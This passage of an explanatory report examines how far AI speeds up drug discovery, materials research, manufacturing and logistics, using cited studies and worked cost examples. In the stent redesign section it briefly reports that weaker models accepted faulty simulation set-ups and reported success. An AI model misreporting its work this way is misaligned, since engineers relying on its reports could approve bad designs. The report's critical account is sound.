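*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, which is that most AI companies have worked on well-understood targets and familiar kinds of molecule that were less likely to cause safety problems anyway. If so, some of the phase I advantage comes from choosing easier projects. Drugs for new targets, such as rentosertib, are a better test of AI, but there are still very few.

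ProMarket concludes that trials and their failures account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug, and that AI has so far made almost no difference there. The cost example supports this because a phase I success rate of 87 percent, with no improvement in later phases, barely changes what the company spends per approved drug.

### What regulators can change

Some of the delay comes from rules rather than biology. In December 2022 the US Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animers before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to gradually replace animal tests for many antibody drugs with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. If this saved a full year, a twelve-year programme would be 8 percent shorter. The gain would be much larger if the new tests were better at predicting which drugs fail in people, but companies will need years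 of trial results to find out whether they are.

AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a statistical method from the company Unlearn, which predicts how each patient would do on a placebo and adjusts the results for that prediction. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with patients' actual outcomes, they explain 25 percent of the variation (0.5² = 0.25), so a trial needs about 25 percent fewer patients for the same precision, such as 240 instead of 320. Recruitment would finish sooner, but each patient would still take the drug for as long as before.

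### From a predicted crystal to a usable material

A new material goes through a series of steps similar to a drug's, but without clinical trials. Software first predicts which arrangements of atoms are stable, meaning they have less energy than any mixture of competing compounds. Researchers then have to find a recipe, make a sample and confirm that it is the predicted material. Engineers measure its strength, conductivity or resistance to corrosion, customers qualify it for a particular use, and manufacturers work out how to make it by the tonne. The Materials Genome Initiative, a US government programme, estimated in 2011 that moving a material from discovery to market typically takes 10 to 20 years.

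AI has made the biggest difference to the first step. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. DeepMind judged about 380,000 of them to be the most stable. Other researchers had already made 736 of GNoME's structures independently.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the structures that other laboratories had made. Those examples show that many predictions are physically sound, but not that the compounds are useful.

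At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and AI interpreted X-ray measurements of the results. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or more than two a day.

In 2024, a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that the A-Lab had found no new materials and that about two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds. In many crystals, two kinds of metal atom share the same positions at random. GNoME-style predictions usually give each kind its own positions, so software can misidentify a known, disordered crystal as a new, ordered one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a skilled person would analyse the X-ray data better, but replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous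 laboratory could do. The robots ran the experiments, but the checking of the results was weak, and faster synthesis makes that problem worse because it produces more samples to check.

A similar dispute followed in 2025. Microsoft researchers asked their MatterGen system for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured its stiffness at 169 gigapascals. That is a useful result for a design tool, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound was the same as one described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. None of these projects reported a material in commercial production.

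AI is limited less by its knowledge of chemistry than by its reliability over a long piece of research. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that the best models beat the average human expert on more than 2,700 chemistry questions but scored below 20 percent when asked to reproduce whole scientific papers. Stronger models have come out since, so the score for reproducing papers may already be higher.

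One widely quoted study should not count as evidence. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with the help of AI. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

Testing would take time even if AI predicted every crystal correctly. Suppose the pump maker wants a new alloy for a shaft that turns 1,500 times a minute for 6,000 hours a year. Over ten years, the metal bends back and forth 5.4 billion times. A machine that bends a sample 100 times a second takes 625 days to reproduce that. An ultrasonic machine at 20,000 cycles a second takes about three days, but it can heat the metal, and the test ends too soon to show the effects of slow corrosion. Engineers can rely on the fast test only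 if they know how well it predicts the results of the slow one. AI could help establish that, which would speed up the testing of every later alloy.

### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers these limits by asking how much more a task would yield with more intelligence. Amodei calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence*, by analogy with how economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. The gain depends on other factors, which Amodei lists as the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics.

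Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and argues that such AI would gradually find ways around the other limits, for example by inventing better experiments. Amodei also thinks that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so companies need large studies to detect any benefit. A drug that works very well should pass trials more quickly.

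The statistics of trials support that last point. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is:

*16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²*

Suppose patients' yearly changes in lung capacity have a standard deviation of 300 millilitres. Testing a drug that prevents 50 millilitres of loss then takes 1,152 patients, split into two equal groups. Testing one that prevents 100 millilitres takes 288. Doubling the benefit cuts the trial to a quarter of its size, which makes it cheaper and faster to fill. Rentosertib's trial of 320 patients is a reasonable size if the drug works about as well as the early results suggest, but it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

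However, a better drug does not shorten a trial that requires a year of treatment. Zasocitinib beat its rival within 16 weeks partly because doctors can see psoriasis improve on the skin. Lung scarring progresses slowly, so its treatments take longer to test. Companies also need enough patients to detect rare side effects, however large the drug's benefit. So far, the trial results fit Amodei's list of limits better than the forecast of tenfold progress, but they do not refute it, because nearly all of these drugs came from much weaker AI than today's.

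Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's phrase into an economic model. (This is not the Jones who wrote about weak links with Tonetti.) In the model, the benefit of AI to a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severely the remaining tasks hold up the work. A simple version treats every task as a weak link. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of:

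*1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

If AI does 75 percent of the work ten times as fast, research goes 3.1 times as fast. Making the AI infinitely fast raises that only to 4. If the same AI does 90 percent of the work instead, research goes 5.3 times as fast. Giving the AI new tasks, such as laboratory work, eventually helps more than making it faster, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

This explains most of the difference between fields in newer estimates by Benjamin Jones and co-authors. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, they calculate that if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, and could rise three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Wide use of existing AI could double output in some fields.

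If AI were infinitely fast, the simple formula implies that physical work makes up about 7 percent of research in a field with a 15-fold gain, and 25 to 33 percent in one with a three- or fourfold gain. Unlike a statistician, who can test an idea on a computer, a chemist has to heat the powder. The actual estimates may rest on a more complicated model, but the formula shows roughly how little physical work it takes to limit a field's gains.

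Speeding up research also speeds up the arrival of finished products by a smaller factor. If AI made the four years of early research in a twelve-year drug programme instantaneous, the programme would still take eight years, so each drug would arrive only 1.5 times as fast. Automated laboratories could allow faster research in chemistry and biology by doing some of the physical work, if they can also check their own results reliably. They would do less to shorten the eight years of trials, most of which is spent recruiting patients, treating them and waiting for the outcomes.

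## Manufacturing: from a finished design to a running production line

Like a new drug, a new pump has to get from a computer file to a physical product, though it needs no clinical trials. Engineers adapt the design to the machines that will make the pump, toolmakers build the moulds, and programmers write instructions for the cutting machines. The factory then makes trial parts, gets them approved and gradually raises output. For pumps and drugs alike, AI speeds up the desk work much more than the physical steps.

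### Design and simulation

AI agents can turn a written request into a computer model of a mechanism, including how its parts fit together and move (*Can It Actually Work?*, 2026). They can also improve existing parts. Engineers often test a part with a *finite-element simulation*, which divides it into many small pieces and calculates the strain in each.

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the design and run up to 15 simulations, each taking about two hours. It cut the strain in the stent's bends by 32 percent, for $19 of model use. Tosca, an industrial program that refines shapes, cut the strain by about 10 percent with the same number of simulations.

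The real gain may be smaller. An earlier AI design had 25 percent less strain than the original stent in a simpler simulation, but only 14 percent less when Starostina and colleagues used a more detailed one that included squeezing the stent before expanding it. People also had to set up the simulations, because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. A faulty simulation can make a bad design look good, so the set-up still needs an experienced engineer.

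### Tooling and machine programs

Some designs work in a simulation but are hard or impossible to make. A cutting tool may not reach the bottom of a deep, narrow slot, and it cannot cut a perfectly sharp inside corner. Engineers call avoiding such problems *design for manufacture*. Software can check a design for many of them.

*MillBill* (2026) describes an AI system that does some of this checking and then writes the program for a milling machine, which carves a part out of a metal block. A language model chooses the cutters, the speeds and the order of the cuts. Conventional geometry software calculates the cutter's path, simulates the result and reports any errors to the model, which gets up to three attempts. The process takes about 16 minutes per part. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 could write such programs only for simple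 operations like drilling.

In simulated tests on 100 parts, MillBill left 97.4 percent of the surface within 0.1 millimetres of the design. GPT-6 Astra reached 94.3 percent when it wrote its own geometry code. But MillBill's geometry software reached 97.0 percent with a standard plan and no language model, so most of the saving in programming time comes from traditional automation.

MillBill's score of 97.4 percent does not mean that 97 out of 100 parts are usable, because one cut that goes too deep can ruin a part. The seat for a pump's bearing often has to be accurate to a few hundredths of a millimetre, and at a tolerance of 0.05 millimetres the score drops to 89.3 percent. The simulation also leaves out vibration, worn tools and whether a machinist can clamp the part securely. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that even a logically sound program can cause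 a collision if someone has changed the clamps or the size of the metal block. A machinist therefore still has to set up the machine, run the first part cautiously and measure it.

Moulds need even more manual work. AI can help design a mould and program the machines that cut it, but a toolmaker has to finish the steel and fit the pieces together. If the first castings warp as they cool, the toolmaker has to alter the mould and the foundry has to pour another batch.

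### Trial runs and approval

Trial runs use the same machines, metal and staff as normal production. A pump may also need an endurance test, and one that will carry drinking water may need tests to check that its materials do not contaminate the water. AI can draft the test plan and the report, but a 1,000-hour endurance test still takes six weeks. The redesigned stent would need laboratory tests and probably a clinical trial before doctors could use it.

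Approval also makes later improvements more expensive. If AI finds a slightly better impeller every month, the maker may save up the changes and test them together once a year. Cheap redesign is therefore worth more for unregulated parts, such as brackets, than for regulated products, such as stents.

Output usually rises gradually after approval because workers discover problems that the trial runs missed. AI can help by searching for better machine settings, but testing a poor setting produces rejects or slows the line.

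### Small production runs

Cheap engineering matters most when a factory makes few copies of each design. A $100,000 design cost adds $100 to each unit in a run of 1,000, but only $1 in a run of 100,000. The table also includes hypothetical costs of $50,000 for a mould and $60 a unit for materials, labour and machine time, and an assumed 80 percent cut in the design cost from AI.

| Cost per unit | 1,000 units | 100,000 units |
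|---|---|---|
| Materials, labour and machine time | $60 | $60 |
| Mould | $50 | $0.50 |
| Design before AI | $100 | $1 |
| Total before AI | $210 | $61.50 |
| Design with AI | $20 | $0.20 |
| Total with AI | $130 | $60.70 |
| Saving | 38% | 1.3% |

Design makes up 48 percent of the cost of the small run and less than 2 percent of the large one. An industry's average design share mostly reflects its large runs, so it doesn't show which products would benefit most from cheaper design. It also leaves out products nobody makes because the design would cost too much.

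If customers will pay $150 for this product, each sale contributes $90 towards the design and the mould. Before AI, the maker has to sell 1,667 units to break even. With AI it has to sell only 778, which makes it worthwhile to produce a spare part for an old pump that 1,000 people still own. Even if the design were free, the maker would need to sell 556 units to pay for the mould. It could avoid the mould by machining or 3D-printing the part, but each unit would usually cost more.

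Small runs also mean frequent changeovers, in which workers stop a machine and prepare it for the next product. If a changeover takes four hours on a machine that costs $100 an hour, it adds $40 to each unit in a run of 10 and 40 cents in a run of 1,000. The World Economic Forum's *5 takeaways from the world's largest dataset on industrial transformation* (2025) reports that factories that shortened changeovers also tended to deliver faster and have fewer product failures. Standardising changeovers often brought improvements faster than any digital tool.

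### Scrap and downtime

Better quality control saves materials as well as labour. If a foundry rejects 10 percent of its castings, the $4,000 of castings in each pump includes the cost of the rejects. Cutting the reject rate to 5 percent would save up to $211 per pump, compared with $300 from halving the pump maker's engineering and legal bill. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller, because foundries can remelt rejected castings.

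One of the best-documented factory cases comes from Hitachi ABB, which makes chips for trains and power grids in Lenzburg, Switzerland. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) trained a machine-learning model on 1,197 past batches, with 3,614 measurements from 200 production steps. The model predicted each batch's yield, the share of chips that pass the final test. A second calculation estimated how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. Two steps stood out, and in both, some machines produced better chips than others doing the same job.

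Hitachi ABB gave priority to the better machines. Yield loss fell by 21.7 percent compared with the average of the earlier batches, and by 51.3 percent when the company later used the method on another chip. The company kept its yield secret, but if 10 percent of chips had been failing, a 21.7 percent reduction would give the factory 92.2 good chips out of every 100 instead of 90, or 2.4 percent more output from the same silicon. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports an older case in which engineers at another chip maker used a similar analysis to raise the number of wafers that met specifications by 1.3 percent.

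AI can also help people inspect finished products. GE Appliances uses cameras trained to detect errors on its assembly lines in LaFayette, Georgia (Hsu, 2026). *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a field experiment in which factory inspectors received an AI quality score for each product, and some also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. The median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate with scores alone, and 73 percent of the inspectors who had heatmaps did better than the AI on its own. Because every inspector had AI scores, the experiment doesn't show how much AI improves on unaided inspection.

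Larger figures come from weaker evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Smart, sustainable manufacturing* (2025) reports average improvements of more than 50 percent in productivity and 80 percent in defects at the factories in its Lighthouse network. But the Forum chose those factories for their success, and the factories changed many things besides their use of AI.

Evidence that AI reduces downtime from breakdowns is mixed. McKinsey's *Rewiring maintenance with gen AI* describes an AI assistant that cut unplanned downtime by as much as 90 percent by guiding machine operators through repairs. If a line runs 80 hours out of 100 and loses 10 to breakdowns, a 90 percent reduction would raise output by 11 percent without a new machine. But *AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor* (Turlica, 2026) reports a survey in which 58 percent of maintenance teams used AI, while 79 percent saw unplanned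 downtime stay the same or get worse over the past year. If both figures cover the same teams, at least 37 percent used AI and saw no improvement. Their downtime might have been worse without AI, but McKinsey's best case is clearly not typical.

### Chips

Chips are very expensive to design and need very expensive factories. If an advanced chip costs $300 million to design (an illustrative figure), the design adds $300 to the cost of each chip in a run of 1 million and $3 in a run of 100 million. Halving the design cost would save $150 per chip in the smaller run, and many more companies could afford chips designed for one particular job.

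All those chips would still have to be made in fabrication plants, which take years to build. When the plants are full, new designs compete for the same capacity and push up the price of manufacturing. Much of what chip designers save may then go to plant owners, with little reaching buyers. Cheaper design can lower chip prices more once the plants have spare capacity.

AI can increase the output of existing plants by reducing defects, as at Hitachi ABB, or by making each chip smaller. If each chip takes up 10 percent less area, about 11 percent more fit on a wafer. But finding such improvements can use production capacity. Hitachi ABB's production line was so busy that the company agreed to test only two changes.

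### The J-curve in American factories

Successful cases like Hitachi ABB show what AI can do at one factory. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers many more. It uses a mandatory 2021 US Census Bureau survey, which covered about 28,500 plants according to the companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026). It also follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017, and the survivors to 2021. The AI studied includes systems that inspect products, forecast sales or predict breakdowns, but not language models, which became popular later.

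The study found a *J-curve*, in which productivity falls after a firm adopts a new technology and later rises above its starting point. For example, a factory that makes 100 pumps a day might drop to 95 for two years while it reorganises, then rise to 103. It would need three years and four months at the higher rate to make up the lost pumps.

McElheran and colleagues estimated the initial loss in three ways:

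- **Comparing similar plants.** Plants that used more AI, by one standard deviation on the study's index, had 1.3 percent lower TFP. The comparison adjusted for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology.
- **Comparing each firm with its own past.** The same increase in AI use between 2012 and 2017 came with a productivity loss of about 2 percent.
- **Using managers' answers about expertise.** Plants used more AI if their managers did not see a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. If this answer affects productivity only through AI use, it can reveal the effect of AI itself. This method gives a 44 percent loss.

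The 44 percent loss is for the roughly 3 percent of plants that adopted AI only because they had enough expertise, and many of them had little digital data for AI to use. The method may also be flawed, because a manager who overestimates the plant's AI expertise may manage it badly in other ways. McElheran and colleagues checked plants where the manager's answer about expertise did not predict AI use, and found that it did not predict productivity there either. That makes the flaw less likely, but the losses of 1 to 2 percent are more believable for an ordinary factory.

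Other changes in the factories support the idea that the adjustment is costly. By the third method, AI use led plants to hold more unfinished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. For instance, a pump maker might keep extra castings beside a new automated line in case it stops.

Firms that used AI by 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster in sales, employment and labour productivity over those four years. A one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over the period, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5 percent. But these figures exclude firms that closed, so they overstate the average recovery. The data also cannot show when, or whether, the typical firm made up its early losses.

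Younger firms did best. Firms expanding into new markets and plants that make a few products in a continuous flow had smaller initial losses. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. By the third method, about half of their loss came from giving up useful management practices, such as reviewing performance with shop-floor workers and making sure they knew the production targets.

Newer AI may cause a smaller dip because a factory can use a language model without training one on its own data. But the factory still has to rearrange machines, jobs and stocks of parts, which seems to have caused much of the loss in these factories.

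### Data, safety and skilled workers

Many old machines record little or nothing about how they run. The owner of a 30-year-old lathe may have to fit sensors and collect months of measurements before AI can recognise the signs of a breakdown. Workshops that make small batches also have few repeated examples for AI to learn from, because each order is different. The factories that gain most from cheap design can therefore be the hardest places to use AI for quality control. MillBill's approach avoids this problem for machine programming because it starts from the design instead of the workshop's past production data.

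Safety rules limit what AI can control. A metal press has to stop when someone reaches into it, and its builder has to show that it reliably will. That is hard to show for a system that keeps learning, so a factory can leave safety to simple, separately tested controls and let AI adjust other settings within fixed limits. But only about 1 percent of the plant managers in the 2021 survey named uncertainty about regulations or standards as a barrier to AI, while 43 percent named cost and 28 percent named difficulty finding a use for it.

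A shortage of machinists or toolmakers can also reduce the savings from cheaper design. If a workshop can build 20 moulds a year and cheap design brings in orders for 30, customers have to wait or outbid each other. In the small-run example, if the price of the mould rose from $50,000 to $80,000, the saving on each unit would fall from $80 to $50.

AI can relieve part of the shortage by taking over desk work. Suppose a machinist spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week writing programs and 25 hours at the machines. If AI cuts the programming to 3 hours, the machinist can spend 37 hours at the machines, 48 percent more than before. A toolmaker who spends most of the week fitting moulds by hand would gain much less time.

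The more ambitious hope is that AI will let less experienced workers do skilled jobs. Much of what a good foundry worker knows, such as how the sand should feel before pouring, is not in any manual. *IM-Chat* (2025) describes an attempt to collect this kind of knowledge for plastic moulding from interviews with experts, troubleshooting charts and a 227-page machine manual. But interviews can capture only what experts can put into words.

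AI may be able to learn the rest by studying what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had a language model derive advice from real conversations in which maths tutors responded to pupils' mistakes. They then gave each kind of advice to about 90 people who had never tutored maths. Those given the model's advice came closer to the experts' standard than those given the experts' own explanation of their method.

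This is good evidence that AI can find useful know-how that experts do not mention. But a tutoring conversation is already text, while a foundry would need cameras and sensors to record what its workers do, and some of their skill is manual. Direct tests in manufacturing can be very small. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) asked three staff members at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to rate an AI assistant's answers about operating equipment. Their ratings cannot show whether a beginner would run the machines any better with the assistant's help.

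## Logistics: planning, paperwork and driving

Castings and motors have to reach the pump factory, and the finished pump has to reach its buyer. Moving goods involves information work, such as choosing routes, hiring trucks, writing contracts, clearing customs and deciding how much stock to hold. AI already does a good deal of this, but most of the money goes on physical operations: driving, fuel, vehicles, loading and ports.

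### What a mile of trucking costs

Running a heavy truck in the United States cost an average of $2.336 a mile in 2025, the highest figure the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026) has recorded. The table combines figures from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) and Wolfe's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026).

| Item | Cost per mile | Share |
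|---|---|---|
| Driver's wages and benefits | $1.028 | 44% |
| Fuel | $0.482 | 21% |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance | $0.106 | 5% |
| Tyres | $0.050 | 2% |
| Tolls, permits and licences | $0.051 | 2% |

There is no line for dispatchers or clerks, so a freight broker's accounts are a better guide to the cost of information work. A broker finds trucks for *shippers*, the companies that want goods moved. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, had revenue of $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to C.H. Robinson (2026). Of every $100 in revenue, about $85 paid for transport and for goods the company resells. Another $10 covered operating expenses, including $7 for staff, and $5 was operating profit.

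Halving the broker's staff costs would therefore cut what customers pay by about 3.5 percent, or $14 of the $400 freight charge in the pump example, if the broker passed on the whole saving. Shippers and trucking companies also employ planners and clerks, so the full share of information work is higher.

### Empty miles, part-full trucks and spare stock

Better planning can also reduce the physical work. If trucks run empty for a share *e* of their miles, each loaded mile requires this many miles in total:

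*1 / (1 − e)*

A truck that runs empty for 15 percent of its miles drives 1.176 miles for every loaded mile. At 10 percent, it drives 1.111 miles, or 5.6 percent less for the same freight. At ATRI's average cost per mile, this would cut the cost of a loaded mile from $2.75 to $2.60. The real saving would be slightly smaller because an empty truck burns less fuel than a loaded one.

Software can find a return load near where a truck has just unloaded, or reschedule a pickup by an hour so that one truck can do two jobs. But if 100 truckloads leave a farming region each week and only 80 come in, at least 20 of the 200 trips in and out will be empty, however good the software is.

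Empty running rose to an average of 16.7 percent of miles in 2024 (CDLLife, *Fuel costs down but trucking ‘severely squeezed’ by low rates*) and rose again in 2025 (Lockridge, 2026, *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession*). Freight was scarce in both years, which makes return loads harder to find. Any gains from planning software were too small to offset the weak market, but the increase doesn't prove that the software fails. Large delivery companies have used routing software for decades and have already made some of the easier savings.

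Fuller trucks save money in much the same way. If a truck carries an average of 22 pallets per trip instead of 20, moving the same number of pallets takes 9 percent fewer trips.

Forecasting can reduce stocks. Companies keep *safety stock* in case demand is higher than expected before the next delivery, and a standard formula for it is:

*z × σ × √L*

Here *σ* is the typical error in a forecast of one day's demand, *L* is the number of days until new stock arrives, and *z* depends on how much risk of running out the company accepts. Suppose the pump maker's forecasts of seal demand are typically off by 10 a day, new seals take nine days to arrive, and the company accepts a 5 percent risk of running out, for which *z* is 1.65. It then needs about 50 spare seals. If AI reduces the forecast error to 8 a day, the company needs about 40. If quicker ordering and customs clearance cut the wait to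 four days instead, it needs about 33.

### Quotes, bookings and customs forms

C.H. Robinson was using 30 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, when its finance chief spoke to the trade publication FreightWaves for *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*. In October 2026 the company extended its agents to sea freight, air freight and customs clearance, according to *C.H. Robinson führt Lean AI für Seefracht, Luftfracht und Zollabfertigung ein* (2026). The agents cut the time needed to quote a price for international freight from days to minutes, according to STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

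C.H. Robinson also studied two of its older agents on truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026, and found a statistically significant link between using the agents and better operations. The link could partly reflect which shipments the agents handled, since simple, predictable ones are easier to automate.

In international trade, *freight forwarders* arrange a shipment's whole journey and handle much of its paperwork. In the Journal of Commerce, Eric Johnson (2026) quotes the head of a forwarding software company who expects AI to cut the cost of routine file handling by 15 to 35 percent within two to three years. The saving would be largest on repeated routes with clean data, and smallest on imports where something often goes wrong.

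Johnson uses an illustrative cost of $180 for handling a shipment's paperwork in the destination country, compared with $120 in the country of origin, where wages are often lower. A 35 percent saving would reduce the $180 to $117. If we assume, for illustration, that the shipment costs $4,000 in total, that saves 1.6 percent of the total. Another software executive told Johnson that total handling costs could eventually fall to a third or a fifth of their current level, but called the long run speculation. Most of the people Johnson quotes sell automation.

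AI can read an invoice, suggest a tariff code for each product and fill in the customs declaration. A wrong code can lead to the wrong duty and a penalty, so someone still has to check the codes for unusual goods. The duty stays the same, and on many imports it is far more than the cost of preparing the declaration.

### Whether shippers got the savings

C.H. Robinson says its productivity has risen by more than 60 percent since the end of 2022. If pay per employee had stayed the same, handling today's freight without that gain would cost about $4 more per $100 of revenue. Customers do not seem to have received much of this saving.

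The next table applies the changes in prices, costs and gross profit per mile that C.H. Robinson reported, excluding fuel surcharges, to a truckload that cost the customer $100 in the second quarter of 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100.00 | $125.50 |
| Trucking company receives | $87.00 | $112.30 |
| Broker keeps | $13.00 | $13.20 |

The broker kept about the same amount per mile but needed fewer people. Average headcount fell 10.8 percent over the year, while operating profit rose 18.4 percent. Total staff costs rose slightly because of bonuses, so the cost per employee rose about 13 percent. Shareholders and the remaining staff gained, partly because of AI and partly because the company earned more on air freight and on shipments too small to fill a truck.

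Customers paid $3.50 less than the roughly $129 a broker would have charged if it still took 13 percent of the bill. But the smaller margin is weak evidence that brokers passed cost savings on to customers, because brokers often agree prices with customers in advance, and their percentage margins shrink when the price of trucks jumps.

Customs work provides better evidence. C.H. Robinson's gross profit per customs transaction fell 7.5 percent, as competition would cause if paperwork became cheaper. However, sudden changes in US tariffs may have pushed up fees in the spring of 2025, the period used for comparison.

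C.H. Robinson reported that its operating profit rose 22.6 percent, or about $41 million, in the third quarter of 2025. The year-earlier figure included a $57 million loss on the sale of its European trucking business. Without that loss, profit would have fallen.

Johnson describes a disagreement among forwarders about who will benefit from the savings. WiseTech, which makes forwarding software, changed its pricing in a way that suggested customers would expect a share. Graham Cousins, a former forwarding executive, warned that if one company uses its savings to cut prices, the rest will have to follow. That would benefit shippers at forwarders' expense. JP Morgan expects large forwarders' margins to widen by 2028, which implies that they will keep a substantial part of the savings.

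Trust may protect established brokers. Overdrive's *Will AI kill brokerages?* quotes an analyst who argues that cargo theft has made dealing with a known company more important. A new broker with cheap software still has to convince a shipper that the truck will turn up and the load will arrive.

Trucking companies have had little profit to give up. They cut non-driver staff by an average of 7.8 percent in 2025, but ATRI treats this as cost-cutting in a weak market, and most types of carrier still had operating margins below 1 percent. *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that freight rates rose in 2026 despite weak demand because rising costs and stricter enforcement had removed trucks from the market.

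*Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that diesel has become nearly 60 percent more expensive since 2025. An increase of that size would add about 29 cents to the cost of a mile, almost twice the saving from cutting empty miles from 15 to 10 percent of all miles.

AI is raising the price of some freight, because companies building AI data centres flew in so much equipment in the third quarter of 2026 that aircraft space became scarce. A pump maker that needs an urgent part by air has to compete for the same space. Expeditors, a large freight forwarder, increased its revenue by 42 percent that quarter with only 1 percent more staff (24/7 Wall St., *Expeditors International Q3 2026*, 2026). C.H. Robinson's gross profit per tonne of air freight rose 28.5 percent in the same quarter (STAT Times, *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth*, 2026).

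### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks could save much more than cheaper paperwork because the driver accounts for 44 percent of a truck's cost per mile. In spring 2025, Aurora, which develops self-driving systems, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the truck. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software still drove. By October 2025 its trucks had covered 100,000 driverless miles, and it was extending the service to the 600-mile route between Fort Worth and El Paso.

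Kodiak, a competitor, has run driverless trucks on private roads in the oilfields of west Texas. At the end of October 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak had an agreement for 75 trucks and a new route in Texas, but the company was still preparing for its first driverless highway service.

Aurora said its system had caused no crashes in those 100,000 miles, but that is only slightly more than the 86,000 miles that the average truck in ATRI's data covers in a year. By a common statistical rule, if an event has not happened in *n* miles, its highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*. American heavy trucks have roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe. Evidence about minor crashes will come sooner because they are more common.

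The law on driverless trucks varies by state. Texas allows them but passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation. In April 2025, California's regulator proposed letting companies test driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which the state had long banned. Some national rules are also written for trucks with someone on board, such as the rule that the driver of a broken-down truck must set out warning devices on the road within ten minutes.

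By ATRI's figures, a driverless system is cheaper than a human driver only if its sensors, software, remote staff and extra inspections cost less than $1.03 a mile in total. If they cost 60 cents, the operator saves 43 cents a mile, or 18 percent.

That saving can disappear on short trips. If people still drive each load between customers and highway terminals, adding $150 per trip, the highway section has to be at least 350 miles long to break even. A 240-mile driverless trip from Dallas to Houston would lose money, while a 600-mile trip would save about $107. Delivering straight to a customer's yard avoids the extra cost, but the truck has to handle local streets and loading docks.

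A driverless truck can also work longer hours. American rules limit drivers to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour break, and ATRI's average truck is moving for only about 18 percent of the year, assuming a speed of 55 miles an hour. Running the truck for longer gets deliveries there sooner and spreads annual costs over more miles. The saving on the vehicle itself is limited, because a truck that covers twice the distance each year wears out sooner.

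Safer driving may not make insurance cheaper either. The rate of truck crashes that caused injuries was 15.3 percent lower in 2024 than in 2019, according to ATRI. But insurance premiums rose from 7.1 cents a mile in 2019 (ATRI 2025) to 10.6 cents in 2025. ATRI blames more expensive crashes and larger legal payouts. Companies with more than 1,000 trucks spend another 3.6 cents a mile on litigation. Cheaper legal work could help the people suing them as much as it helps their defence.

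### Warehouse robots

Most warehouse robots reduce the time workers spend walking. Suppose a worker collects 60 items an hour and spends half that time walking between shelves. If robots bring the shelves to the worker, output can at most double to 120 items an hour. At a wage of $24 an hour, that would cut the labour cost from 40 cents an item to 20, before the cost of the robots. Cutting it further requires a machine that can pick up thousands of differently shaped objects without dropping or crushing them.

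Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025 and said that robots helped with about three-quarters of its deliveries. "Helped" can mean that a robot moved a shelf or sorted a parcel while people did the rest. Most warehouses have much less automation. The research firm Interact Analysis forecast that about a quarter of warehouses would have some automation by 2027. That figure counts buildings, so it doesn't show how much of the handling machines do. A small warehouse with irregular goods may never have enough work to pay for a conveyor system.

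### Ports, roads and borders

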